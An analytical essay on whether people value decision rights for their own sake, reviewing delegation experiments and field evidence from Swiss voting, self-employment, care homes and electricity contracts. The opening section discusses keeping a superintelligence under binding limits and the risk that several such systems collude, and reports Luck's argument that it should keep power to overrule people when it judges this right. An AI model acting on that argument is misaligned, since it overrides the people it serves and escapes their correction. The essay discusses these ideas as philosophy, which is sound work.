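A ruler can make someone independent by giving up the power to interfere, as when a master frees a slave and cannot reclaim them. If a superintelligence found that people wanted independence badly enough, it might place limits on itself that it could never remove.

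Rost considers how limits could bind a system capable enough to overcome them. The system might value accepting them, but then they last only as long as its values do, and Sparrow would see this as one more form of goodwill. It might be built so that it cannot break them, but Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated this for a system so capable. Or it might not be capable enough to break them, which contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence. Rost adds that it might come to endorse the limits through its own reasoning, because it could govern better if people trusted it, and leaves open whether this differs from valuing them.

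Self-binding adds to these possibilities because the superintelligence would design its own constraints. It might build constraints that human engineers could not, or deliberately make itself less capable. People would still need a way to check that the constraints held, because otherwise they would be relying on the system's own assurances.

Sparrow considers a system whose design prevents it from ever wanting to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could build it, and that something with such limited desires would count as an agent. Luck replies that most people cannot genuinely desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow's doubt could also undermine his own argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard republican view is that only agents can dominate, which is why bad weather does not. If the system isn't an agent,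 then on that view it isn't anyone's master. Some theorists reject this restriction, and the encyclopedia describes a case that supports them. In some warehouses, algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of people who fall behind, and the workers cannot contest the result.

Permanent limits on a superintelligence could also be dangerous. Luck imagines a future in which new technology corrupts people and they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. A superintelligence that could never act against their interests would let them go ahead. Luck thinks one that could stop them is clearly better, and concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as is compatible with a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Such a system would let a parent scold a child too harshly but would stop them burning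 the child with a cigarette. These examples are about protecting others, so they don't show that the system should keep the power to overrule people for their own good. But a system that can stop a war can probably stop someone changing jobs, and it would be hard to give up the second power while keeping the first.

Pettit's theory allows a compromise. He thinks people need protection mainly in the basic liberties, such as speech, association, moving house and managing their own affairs, and this protection has to be adequate but need not be absolute. His test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He accepts that social norms, and the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, can be enough to restrain the powerful. It is less clear what would restrain a superintelligence, which might not mind being slighted.

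Rost suggests using several systems that check one another. This would remove the single master, but people would then depend on the systems not joining forces. Republican theorists already face a version of this problem, because some group of people could always stop any given person from doing what they want. If that possibility were enough for domination, nobody would ever have been free. Republicans usually answer that most such groups are not organised to act together, but superintelligences might find it very easy to organise.

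### Do people mind where their control comes from?

People might want control without caring that they have it by permission. Luck argues for this by comparison with God. An all-powerful God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power, so Sparrow's argument seems to imply that people should not want God to exist. Someone who found the argument convincing could accept this. But many people hope that a good God exists, and they don't seem to think of God as a master they would be better off without. That is some evidence that people mind another's power less when they trust whoever holds it, although believers may think that a creator has a claim on them that a machine would lack.

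The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit discusses, thinks people's deeper complaint is about subordination, which means standing below another person in a hierarchy. On Pettit's reading, subordination requires the people involved to register the difference in power, for instance when the stronger party uses it or the weaker party submits to it. The stronger party could therefore end subordination, but not domination, by declining to use or endorse its power. Kolodny also thinks that only individual human beings can subordinate one another. If he is right about what people mind, a superintelligence that held back might give them what they want, and perhaps could not subordinate them at all. Pettit thinks domination is present even when nobody feels it, so someone who learns years later that another person had power over their basic liberties discovers that they were less free than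 they had believed.

Whether ordinary people side with Pettit or Kolodny is partly a factual question that an experiment could help answer. Participants would choose between two versions of the same decision right, one irrevocable and one that the other party could revoke at will. They would have to be certain that the other party would never revoke it, because otherwise they would have a practical reason to avoid the revocable version. People who want independence should then pay extra for the irrevocable version, and people who want only to decide should not.

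## What people pay in experiments to keep a decision

Economists have mostly studied whether people will pay anything at all to decide for themselves, which is a simpler question than whether they would pay extra for a decision right that nobody could revoke. Watching who delegates doesn't answer the simpler question, because someone who doesn't care who decides might still refuse to delegate. Overconfidence or distrust can explain a refusal, as with Scanlon's decorator. So can ambiguity aversion, economists' term for the tendency of many people to accept worse odds to avoid unknown ones. A shop owner may refuse to hand the accounts to a better bookkeeper because she knows roughly how often she makes mistakes but has no idea how often the bookkeeper does. Or she may dread the regret she would feel if she hired someone and the accounts went wrong.

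Laboratory studies have found several reasons why people delegate too little. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, reviews an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening in which principals, people who own a decision and may hand it to an agent, kept decisions even when they would have earned more by delegating. They did so especially after agents had overruled them, which suggests that regret was a cause. In an experiment by Danz and colleagues, participants ran an imaginary football club, and the managers left too few decisions about new players to their coaches. The main cause was hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the result is known, that the right answer was obvious all along.

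### How to price a decision right

Bartling and colleagues avoided this problem by having people value the same gambles twice, once with a decision right at stake and once without.

Their experiment began with a delegation game. Over ten rounds, each principal met a series of strangers in the role of agent. The principal started each round with the right to run a risky project. Whoever ended up with that right chose between two projects, one usually better for the principal and the other usually better for the agent. They also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. They alone paid for this effort, in points, and the cost rose with the square of the effort, so each additional percentage point cost more than the last.

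Both players recorded their choices before they knew whose would count. The principal also stated a minimum effort requirement, the lowest effort at which they would let the agent take over. The computer transferred the decision right only if the agent had independently chosen at least that much effort.

This rule gives the principal a reason to state the exact level of effort at which they are indifferent between keeping the project and giving it away. If they demand more, they may keep a project they would rather have given away, and if they demand less, they may give it to an agent who works less hard than they can accept. Guessing what the agent will do doesn't help, for the same reason that a seller at an auction gains nothing by setting a secret reserve price above or below what the item is worth to them.

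In one round, if the project succeeded, the principal's preferred project paid the principal 220 points and the agent 190, and the agent's preferred project paid the principal 190 and the agent 220. If the project failed, each received 100 points. Effort cost 0.01 points times the square of the effort level.

Suppose the principal would choose their own project and an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. After that cost, they have a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, or 136 on average. If the agent runs their own project instead, the principal pays nothing for effort and gets 190 points for a success and 100 for a failure. A principal who cared only about average earnings would demand an effort of 40 from the agent, because a 40 percent chance of 190 and a 60 percent chance of 100 also average 136.

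A principal who demands an effort of 60 is, by their own account, indifferent between running the project themselves and letting the agent run it with the same chance of success. But letting the agent run it pays the principal more if the project succeeds (190 rather than 184) and more if it fails (100 rather than 64). The average payoff is 154 points with the agent in charge and 136 with the principal in charge, so running the project themselves must give the principal something else worth 18 points.

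Principals might keep a project for reasons other than valuing the decision right. The agent earns less when running the project, because the agent has to pay for the effort, and a kind principal might keep it for that reason. Others might dislike the risk in either keeping or delegating. The experiment therefore had another part after the delegation game. Principals saw 20 gambles in random order and stated the certainty equivalent of each. Nobody told them that the gambles came from their own earlier choices. For each round, one gamble copied what they would have faced by keeping the project, and the other copied delegating at exactly their minimum requirement. The gambles also paid another participant whatever the agent would have received.

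To encourage honest answers, the computer drew a random sum for any gamble that counted towards earnings. If the sum was at least as large as the stated price, the participant received it; otherwise, they played the gamble. If the principal in the example priced the gamble that came with control at 136 points and the other at 154, the decision right was worth 18 points to them, or 13 percent of the first price. Both prices already reflected their attitudes to risk and to the other person's earnings.

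### How much it was worth

In the original experiment, run in Switzerland, principals priced the delegation gambles 16.7 percent higher on average than the control gambles. A large majority of principals placed a positive value on deciding. In the example above, the average principal would have demanded an effort of about 65 from the agent rather than 40.

Later experiments found similar results. *A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and software, and found an average premium of 17.0 percent among 60 principals. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) ran versions of it in France and Japan and found premiums of 13 to 25 percent, with 89 percent of principals placing a positive value on control. People who valued control more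 than others in one round tended to do so in other rounds, though the correlation was only moderate.

Bartling and colleagues considered several rival explanations. Overconfidence about the project cannot explain the result, because effort determines the exact odds of success and everyone knows them. Pessimism about how hard the agent will work cannot explain it either, because the principal sets the effort required for delegation. The calculation assumes that the agent will pick the project that is worse for the principal. A principal who expected a better choice would have asked for less effort, so this assumption, if anything, makes the measured value of keeping the decision too low.

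They also tested each participant for illusion of control and for loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Neither was correlated with the value people placed on deciding, and the Cologne study found the same. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening had used the loss-aversion test to measure regret aversion, so the result is also some evidence about regret. But the test measures which gambles people will accept when they might lose money, which is at best an indirect measure of how they would feel after trusting the wrong person.

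A more serious worry is that the game is hard. High effort by the agent is good for the principal, so a principal who hasn't thought the rule through might demand a lot of it for that reason alone. The data couldn't distinguish this person from someone who loves to decide. Participants had to answer test questions before they could start, and the Cologne replication shows that the number is not due to chance, but a replication would also reproduce a common mistake. Ferreira and colleagues themselves call the set-up abstract and demanding, so simpler experiments are useful even where they control for less.

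Bartling and colleagues also found that the value was lower when the interests of principal and agent conflicted more. The prices of the gambles already include the protection that control gives against people who want something else, so the measured value is that of deciding for its own sake, which need not rise with conflict. Meemann suspects that responsibility plays a part, since deciding may be less attractive when one's own gain comes at another person's expense. If so, the figures from games with a conflict of interest may understate what people would pay to keep a decision from someone who only wanted to help them.

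### Bets on oneself

In the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time. If they had cared only about money and followed their own estimates of who would answer correctly, they would have done so 56.4 percent of the time. Accurate estimates would have favoured the participant in half of all bets, so overconfidence explains 6.4 percentage points of the excess over 50 percent, and a preference for relying on oneself explains the other 8.5.

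A 2012 draft of the paper, which reported a smaller gap (59.9 against 56.3 percent), describes the design in more detail. Participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chances of a correct answer. They did not yet know that they would have to bet, so they had no reason to distort their estimates to justify a later choice. When they bet, the screen showed only the two estimates, not the questions.

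The draft also shows that the range of 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings comes from two ways of estimating the price people put on control. About four fifths of participants behaved as if they had a fixed price, betting on themselves whenever it cost less than that. Their choices only give limits for this price. Someone who bets on themselves when it costs nothing, and on their partner when betting on themselves would cost $4, could have any price in between. The average price is $1.19 if one assumes the midpoint, and $0.62 if one assumes a price of zero for everyone who never knowingly gave up money.

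On this stricter assumption, only 18 of 69 participants had a positive price, giving up about $3 on average to bet on themselves. Most of the rest still liked to rely on themselves when it was free. Of the 26 participants with a price of zero who faced at least one exact tie, 19 bet on themselves every time. The average therefore combines a minority who would pay quite a lot for control with a larger group for whom it mattered little except when the options were tied.

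Ambiguity is harder to rule out here than in the delegation game, because people usually know more about their own knowledge than about a stranger's. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some participants more information. One group saw how confident the partner was about each question. Another also saw the partner's score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. If dislike of unknown odds were behind the premium, it should have shrunk with more information. Across all bets, it fell from 4.4 percentage points with no extra information to 0.4 with the most, but the average price per person rose from about $0.80 to about $1.50. The two measures differ partly because a few people in the best-informed group kept betting on their partners. That group had only 26 people, so the draft's conclusion that the preference is distinct from ambiguity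 aversion seems too strong.

The experiment doesn't measure regret. Someone who backs a stranger and loses may blame themselves in a way they would not if their own answer had been wrong. The experiment also treats betting on oneself as control, but participants chose which answer to bet on in every case, so they were deciding even when they bet on their partner. They paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance, which is close to wanting to make a decision but not quite the same.

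### Keeping a guess from a better guesser

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked fifty participants in London to pick the winning shape from each of a series of pairs of coloured shapes. In some blocks a correct choice won £10, and in others a wrong one lost £10. No rule governed which shape won, so the task needed no skill and everybody was right half of the time. A guess was therefore worth £5 on average in the blocks with gains.

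After a long practice session, participants could hand each choice to an artificial advisor, which they knew was a computer algorithm. They saw its success rate and its fee. The advisor was the better option on half of the trials, but participants used it on only 29 percent. They kept the choice almost half of the time when the advisor was better, and handed it over only about 5 percent of the time when it was worse. So they took the success rate and fee into account, but nearly all of their mistakes came from keeping choices.

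The average participant became indifferent only when the advisor offered £8.15, a control premium of £3.15. Part of this premium came from overconfidence, since participants thought they were right 57 percent of the time. Correcting for that belief reduced the premium to £2.50. In the blocks with losses, the corrected premium was £3.53, and the difference between gains and losses was not significant. This counts against one simple explanation based on regret, in which people avoid making choices that can only turn out badly.

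Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how well they had delegated. The answers were accurate on average, and the researchers concluded that people knowingly chose to lose money. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because an accurate average can hide many people who were wrong in opposite directions, and participants' estimates were only modestly correlated with how well they had done.

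Participants also saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate, but estimated their accuracy only once, at the end. Some may have kept the pairs they had a hunch about and felt surer about those than about the rest. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that ambiguity aversion may also have contributed, because delegating may have felt more uncertain even though participants knew the advisor's exact success rate. Guessing may also have been more fun than watching a message that the advisor was choosing.

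Participants also gave up less money than it appears, because their earnings depended on the average of ten trials drawn at random from 120. Giving up £2.50 on one trial therefore cost about 2 pence on average, and over the whole session a typical participant lost about 70 pence by being reluctant to delegate. The other experiments likewise paid out on only a few randomly chosen decisions. Economists use this method because people should treat each decision as if it were the one that counted, but it meant that nobody had to give up much money to decide for themselves.

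### Choosing between equally good options

Another way to isolate the value of deciding is to offer people a choice between options they like equally. Meemann first found the odds at which each of 107 participants in Hamburg liked both gambles in a pair equally. She then asked what they would pay, up to one euro, to choose between the two themselves rather than have chance or another participant choose for them. Choosing could not get them a gamble they liked better, so any payment must be for the choice itself.

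Participants offered to pay in 52 percent of cases, and those offers averaged 52 cents, or about 6.5 percent of what participants typically earned in that part of the experiment. Eleven percent of participants never offered anything. Meemann's main results stayed the same when she accounted for illusion of control, ambiguity aversion, loss aversion and a dislike of two-stage gambles.

Participants still placed a positive value on choosing in this design, which does not require them to understand a minimum effort requirement. Its weakness is that people's statements of indifference are imprecise, and someone who slightly prefers one gamble has a small practical reason to pay for the choice. Participants also offered much more to choose between gambles with gains if they had already been through the gambles with losses (7.9 points on average, against 4.9 for those who started with gains). Because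 the amounts depended on context, a system could not establish what deciding is worth to a person by asking only once.

Recent studies have looked beyond university laboratories. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, a 2023 working paper based on a large online sample, found that people differed greatly in how much they valued choosing when it brought no practical benefit. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025), Freundt and Herz measured the preference in large samples of the general population in nine countries. It was widespread, but its strength varied starkly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity. It is equally unlikely that the preference is peculiar to European students or that one percentage describes everybody. *The Value of Choice*, which reports an experiment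 with a large German sample, estimated that the average person would pay to avoid an additional choice, although 41 percent would pay to have it.

### What the payment buys

All these experiments measure a remainder, which several motives could explain. Participants might be paying for power over the other person, which would support Adam Smith's remark about the love of domination. They might be paying to keep someone else from deciding what happens to them, as republicans such as Pettit would expect. Or they might want to carry out their own decision, whoever else is involved.

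Ferreira and colleagues separated these motives by changing who would take over from the principal. In one version it was another participant, as in the original experiment. In another it was a computer program that made decisions on behalf of a participant who did nothing but receive the earnings. In the last it was a computer program alone, with no other person involved. Principals' average value for the decision right, in points, was as follows:

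| Who decides if the principal delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 41 | 19 |
| A computer, on behalf of a passive participant | 42 | 31 |
| A computer, with no other person involved | 37 | 41 |

Replacing the participant who would otherwise decide with a computer that acted on their behalf made almost no difference to the value in France and raised it in Japan. It should have lowered the value if people wanted independence from others, since that wish can matter only when another participant would decide. Removing the passive participant tested for a wish for power, which can matter only when someone else's earnings are at stake. This lowered the value only slightly in France and again raised it in Japan. None of these differences was significant at the 5 percent level. The value that remained when only a computer was involved was large and highly significant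 in both countries. Ferreira and colleagues attribute it to self-reliance, the desire to implement one's own decision.

The researchers had expected all three motives to matter. If the result is right, it should be easier to satisfy everyone's preferences at once, because wanting to carry out one's own decisions conflicts with other people's wishes much less than wanting to rule them does. The result also suggests that people will pay to keep a decision from a machine, and not only from a person they might resent. However, the machine in this experiment had no expertise, since it always chose the project that was worse for the principal and picked its effort at random.

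The evidence for self-reliance is also less direct than for the other two motives. Ferreira and colleagues estimated independence and power by subtracting one version of the experiment from another, which cancels out any mistake that people make equally often in every version. They estimated self-reliance as the remainder, so if some principals demanded too much effort because they misunderstood the rule, their mistake would count as a desire for self-reliance. Additional experiments ruled out one alternative explanation, that people were paying to avoid having chance decide. With about 45 principals in each version in each country, the study could have missed a modest wish for independence.

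In a 2017 experiment that Ferreira and colleagues compare with their own, Neri and Rommeswinkel asked people to bid for the right to implement their own choice. Independence did explain those bids, while power and the mere freedom to choose did not. Meemann's results suggest a way to reconcile the two findings, which is that people may object to someone else choosing for them mainly when they could lose money. When only gains were at stake, her participants paid about the same whether chance or another person would otherwise choose for them, which fits self-reliance. When they stood to lose money, they paid about 6 or 7.5 points to keep the choice from a person, depending on what that person knew, compared with 4.5 to keep it from chance.

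These experiments only weakly test the republican worry. A stranger in a laboratory who might make one decision about a few euros has no lasting power over anyone. The finding that people don't mind such a stranger more than a computer is little evidence of how they would feel under a master who could interfere in anything.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter tested whether people keep this preference when they discuss their choices. They put principals in teams of two, who talked over a chat program and had to agree on every choice. Teams often behave more like the textbook decision maker, who cares only about results, than individuals do, so the researchers expected teams to place a lower value on keeping the decision. The average values were almost the same, at 17.6 percent for teams and 17.0 percent for individuals.

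Teams differed widely in how much they valued the decision right. In 21 of the 30 teams, neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up during the discussions. These teams valued the right at 8.6 percent, about half as much as individuals did, and in four of the ten rounds their value could not be distinguished from zero. In the other nine teams, at least one member did report feeling excluded or giving up, and the average value was 38.7 percent. These nine teams also agreed less often on their first proposals, and their members were more likely to confirm a number before talking to each other.

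One explanation is that discussion corrects errors. A partner who asks why the team is demanding so much effort may talk the other out of it. If so, people would give up perhaps half of the value found in individuals after thinking it through. That would matter a great deal for a system like Yudkowsky's, which acts on what people would want if they knew more. Another explanation is that a shared decision is less one's own, so someone who wants to carry out their own decision has less reason to pay to keep it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also classified the teams by how their members felt afterwards, and only nine were unhappy. Poor communication may have made those teams choose numbers carelessly rather than want more control.

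### Whether people pay more to keep bigger decisions

The case for leaving important decisions to people depends on whether their wish to decide grows with the stakes. The delegation game tests this because five of its ten rounds were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled. In the French version, for example, the principal's best result in the round described earlier was worth €5.50, and in the doubled copy it was worth €11. Bartling and colleagues found that the value people placed on deciding rose roughly in proportion to the stakes, so the percentage stayed about the same. If people had a fixed fondness for deciding, it would have been worth the same number of points in both versions. In the team study, too, the results did not depend on the size of the stakes.

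So the value people place on control grows with the stakes, rather than being a small fixed amount that any serious sum of money would outweigh. But a proportional value has limits as well. If it held at every scale, someone who would give up about 80 cents to keep a €5 decision would give up about €800 to keep a €5,000 one, and would hand over both if keeping them cost twice as much. Their wish to decide would not grow with the skill of whoever offered to take over.

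The percentage also depends on the total it is measured against. In the example, a principal who made no effort would still have received 100 points, so running the project well added only 36. A decision right worth 18 points is 13 percent of everything the principal stood to receive, but half of what their management added. Similarly, measuring the preference against a whole life's wellbeing, most of which no single decision can affect, would give a much smaller percentage than measuring it against the part that the decision could change. The 8 to 15 percent from the quiz, where a wrong answer earned nothing, is therefore not directly comparable with the 16.7 percent from the delegation game.

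The rule is based on a doubling from about €5 to €10, so it is not a reliable guide to medical or political decisions. People might care more about such decisions than the rule predicts, because a career or a treatment expresses who they are in a way that a laboratory project does not. But Meemann's results suggest they might care less when a decision can only turn out badly. Her participants paid more to choose when the possible gains were larger, but less when the possible losses were larger. She interprets this as a wish to shift responsibility for the worst outcomes to someone else. If people feel the same way outside the laboratory, they would pay the least to keep some decisions that could seriously harm them.

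## Evidence from voting, work, care homes and electricity contracts

Outside the laboratory, people have or lack some decision rights for years, and much more than a few euros depends on them. But researchers cannot keep a canton's laws or a person's job the same while changing who decides, so they have to look for groups with similar outcomes but different amounts of say. Most researchers also measure satisfaction rather than what people would pay, so their results are evidence of procedural utility, and only indirectly of how much people want to decide.

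### Voting in Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons give their citizens very different powers to propose laws and challenge new laws or spending in a referendum. Frey and Stutzer scored these powers from 1 to 6, according to how many signatures citizens needed, how long they had to collect them, and how large new spending had to be before voters could challenge it. Geneva had the weakest rights (1.75) and Basel-Landschaft the strongest (5.69). Frey and Stutzer compared the scores with more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which residents rated their satisfaction with life out of 10.

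Residents of cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied, but perhaps only because those cantons had better policies. To separate the two explanations, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies as their Swiss neighbours but generally cannot vote. (Jura was a small exception. According to Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn't always promote equality* (2026), it has let long-term foreign residents vote since 1979.) If stronger rights only improve policy, both groups should benefit. If people also value the rights themselves, citizens should benefit more. The average ratings were as follows:

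| | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | 0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gap of 0.55 points in cantons with weak rights could have many causes, such as foreigners' lower incomes or the difficulty of settling in a new country. The evidence for procedural utility is the extra 0.25 points in cantons with strong rights. This result was significant only at the 10 percent level, both before and after Frey and Stutzer adjusted for age, health, income, language and other differences. In the adjusted figures, each extra point on the index raised the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with their lives by 3.3 percentage points. The increase was 2.3 points smaller for foreigners, so Frey and Stutzer attributed about two thirds of the benefit to the procedure and one third to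 better outcomes.

On these figures, the procedural benefit of having Basel-Landschaft's rights instead of Geneva's is about 9 percentage points. Frey and Stutzer point out that this is more than the 6.5-point gap between people in the top and bottom income brackets. That comparison makes the benefit look a little larger relative to income than it should, because people in the second-highest bracket were more satisfied than those in the top one, and were 9.3 points above the bottom.

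Having the rights seemed to matter more than using them. Satisfaction was no higher in cantons where more people voted in national ballots, or in cantons that held more ballots of their own. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people value being able to take part even if they rarely do, though voting may still be rewarding for those who choose to vote. But a single vote almost never changes a result, so citizens may value the right mainly as a sign that they are full members of the community, which is what Scanlon called symbolic value. That would give a superintelligence a reason to avoid treating people as incompetent, but wanting to be recognized as a full member is different from wanting to settle the matter oneself.

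The comparison also depends on foreigners getting the same outcomes as citizens. Frey and Stutzer defend this assumption by noting that the federal government, not the cantons, sets almost all the rules on foreigners' economic rights. But referendums bring policy closer to what voters want, and foreigners cannot vote. If citizens vote for a sports hall instead of language classes for immigrants, they may end up more satisfied than their foreign neighbours even if nobody values voting for its own sake.

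Later researchers have doubted that direct democracy makes people happier at all. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust relationship once they took language into account. The cantons with the weakest rights are mostly French- or Italian-speaking, so the effect of the rights is hard to separate from that of culture. Frey and Stutzer had also adjusted for language, but in a way that assumed it affected citizens and foreigners equally. If French-speaking Swiss citizens tend to give lower ratings than German-speaking ones, but immigrants in the two regions give similar ratings, the gap between citizens and foreigners would vary as it does in the table.

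Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, separated satisfaction with life from satisfaction with how democracy works, and questioned the theory behind the earlier findings. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect on happiness disappears once the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. This weakens the earlier findings less than it might seem, because if people enjoy having a say, that enjoyment presumably makes them happier by making them more satisfied with democracy. But the result was only marginally significant in the original data and is sensitive to how researchers treat language, so it is weak evidence that people value political rights apart from what those rights bring them.

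### Being one's own boss

Self-employed people make many of the decisions that managers make for employees. In *The Value of Autonomy*, Benz and Frey compared the two groups in 23 countries and found that the self-employed were substantially more satisfied with their work. The difference appeared in Western Europe, North America and elsewhere, and they attributed it directly to greater autonomy. In *Being Independent is a Great Thing* (2008), they reported that the self-employed were more satisfied regardless of income or hours worked. Holding income and hours fixed is meant to isolate the effect of making decisions rather than being subject to someone else's.

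Things other than deciding for oneself may explain part of that difference. A self-employed carpenter may have more varied work than one in a factory, and would perhaps enjoy that variety just as much if someone else assigned the work. People who dislike taking orders are also more likely to start a business, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the average employee would gain from doing the same. And people whose businesses fail often go back to paid jobs, which leaves a more contented group in self-employment.

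People also seem to give up a lot of money to work for themselves. Barton Hamilton's *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000) compared the earnings of self-employed American men with what they could have expected as employees. After ten years in business, the median entrepreneur earned 35 percent less. If all of that were a payment for autonomy, it would be about twice the average premium in the delegation experiments, and people would be paying it every year on most of their income.

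The desire for autonomy probably does not explain the whole earnings gap. Self-employed people often understate their income in surveys, so the true gap may be smaller. Some may also stay in business for a small chance of becoming rich, which median earnings do not capture.

Overoptimism is a more serious objection, because people who expect to earn more by working for themselves aren't knowingly giving up anything. Odermatt, Powdthavee and Stutzer found a related mistake in *Overoptimistic Entrepreneurs* (2017). Newly self-employed people in Germany, including those who stayed in business, on average overestimated how satisfied they would be with their lives five years later.

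Overoptimism is a better explanation for why people start businesses than for why they like running them. Someone who went into business only for the money, and then earned a third less than in a job, should be unhappy with their work, but self-employed people are more satisfied with theirs than employees are. The earnings and the satisfaction together are therefore better evidence that people value deciding for themselves than either is alone. Studies agree much less on whether self-employed people are more satisfied with their lives as a whole, so worry or lack of free time at home may offset some of what they gain at work.

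Employers also have interests of their own, and people may enjoy self-employment partly because it frees them from managers who are unfair, incompetent or mainly concerned with profit. A superintelligence that wanted only to satisfy people's preferences would have none of these faults, so studies of the self-employed cannot show how much of their satisfaction would remain if the alternative were working for it.

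### Choice in care homes

Care homes are a closer comparison, because their staff often mean well and know more than the residents do about medicine and diet. The best-known experiment, Langer and Rodin's *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), tested whether residents were frail partly because they had so few decisions to make. At a meeting on one floor of a Connecticut nursing home, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

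Langer and Rodin found that residents on the first floor became more alert, more active and happier than those on the second. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average happiness rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65 among residents with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 among the others between one week before the meetings and three weeks after. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level, but the measure covered only 45 residents, about half of those the researchers approached.

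The experiment became famous for Rodin and Langer's 18-month follow-up, which found that 7 of 47 residents in the group with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Rodin and Langer had made an error in their calculation and published a correction a year later. Green (2014) noted that the corrected probability of getting such a large difference by chance was about 8 percent, and doubted that the journal would have published the finding with that figure. Hall, in *Hotels and Houseplants*, counted more than 900 citations of the follow-up and possibly as few as three of the correction.

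The death rate in one group was half that in the other, and the study was too small to rule out a real benefit, so Hall goes too far in concluding that responsibility had no true effect on deaths. His objection to the design is stronger. Langer and Rodin assigned treatments to whole floors so that neighbours would not discuss them, so in effect they compared one floor with one other. Kinder nurses, more sunlight or healthier residents on one floor could have produced the same results. Analysing the residents as if each had been assigned separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

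Even a perfect version of Langer and Rodin's experiment would not have isolated the effect of having the right to decide, because the residents given more responsibility also heard an encouraging speech and had a plant to care for. People who choose for themselves may also simply get more of what they like. Evidence from more recent reforms has the same problem. *The Distinctiveness of Human Aging II*, a review that still cites their experiment as showing health benefits, describes homes that let residents make more of their own decisions, including when to get up and have breakfast. Adverse health events fell after one such change, but the home had also altered its layout and routines to feel more like a private house.

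An experiment by the psychologist Richard Schulz (1976) came closer to separating control from its effects. Students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. One group of residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second group had no control over similar visits but knew in advance when the student would come. A third group got visits without warning, and a fourth got none. Residents who controlled the visits were healthier and more active afterwards than those who had surprise visits or none. But those who only knew when to expect the student did about equally well, so the benefit seems to have come from looking forward to the visits rather than choosing them.

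Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed the same residents for three and a half years after the visits ended. Those who had controlled or predicted their visits declined in health and zest for life, while the other two groups stayed about the same. Losing a visitor cannot fully explain the decline, because the residents with surprise visits also lost their visitors and did not decline. With only about ten residents in each group, a few illnesses could have produced the pattern. If the pattern is real, it suggests that giving people something they can rely on and then withdrawing it may be worse than never giving it to them.

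This finding is a warning for anyone who would give people control that they can easily take back. It is not evidence that people mind an unused power to take control back, which was the republicans' complaint. It also doesn't show that control in particular mattered, because the residents who could only predict their visits declined too.

### Letting the utility switch off the air conditioner

Some electricity companies pay households for permission to switch off their air conditioners or water heaters remotely when power is short. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) cites an industry survey of 32 such programmes, in which participation ranged from 0.3 to 30.4 percent and averaged 9.4 percent. Households may stay away because they want to control their own appliances, but surveys and focus groups also show that many distrust energy companies. Others may never have read the offer. We therefore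 can't tell from low participation alone how much people value control.

Korting explains how one could isolate the value of deciding for oneself. Suppose an hour of air conditioning on a hot afternoon is worth $3 to a household and normally costs 75 cents. Under one contract, the company turns the air conditioner off on the one day in ten when power is short. Under another, the company raises the price on those days to $3.35, and the household turns the air conditioner off itself because cooling now costs more than it is worth. The household is equally hot and pays the same bill under both contracts, so it should prefer the second only if it cares who operates the switch.

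Korting did not test this on real households. She built a laboratory version with 180 students at Cornell University, who earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle. They had 30 seconds, but could often pay for a full minute, which played the part of the air conditioning. In the basic version, a participant had an 80 percent chance of being able to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20 percent chance of not being able to buy it at all. Participants stated the highest fixed price they would accept for the extra time to avoid this risk. For someone who cares only about money and is neutral about risk:

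*highest fixed price = (chance of keeping the option × its low price) + (chance of losing the option × what the extra time is worth)*

If the extra time is worth $3 to a participant, this comes to 80 percent of $1.25 plus 20 percent of $3, or $1.60. A participant who would accept a fixed price of up to $1.90 is therefore willing to pay 30 cents (19 percent) more to be sure of keeping the choice.

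The average premium was between 9 and 32 percent, and 76 percent of participants had a positive premium. Doubling the payment per word, or doubling the chance of losing the option, roughly doubled the premium in dollars, so the percentage stayed about the same. Bartling and colleagues had found the same pattern when they doubled the stakes. Korting's result extends this pattern to the risk of losing control, which suggests that people would want about twice as much compensation for a contract that let the company intervene twice as often.

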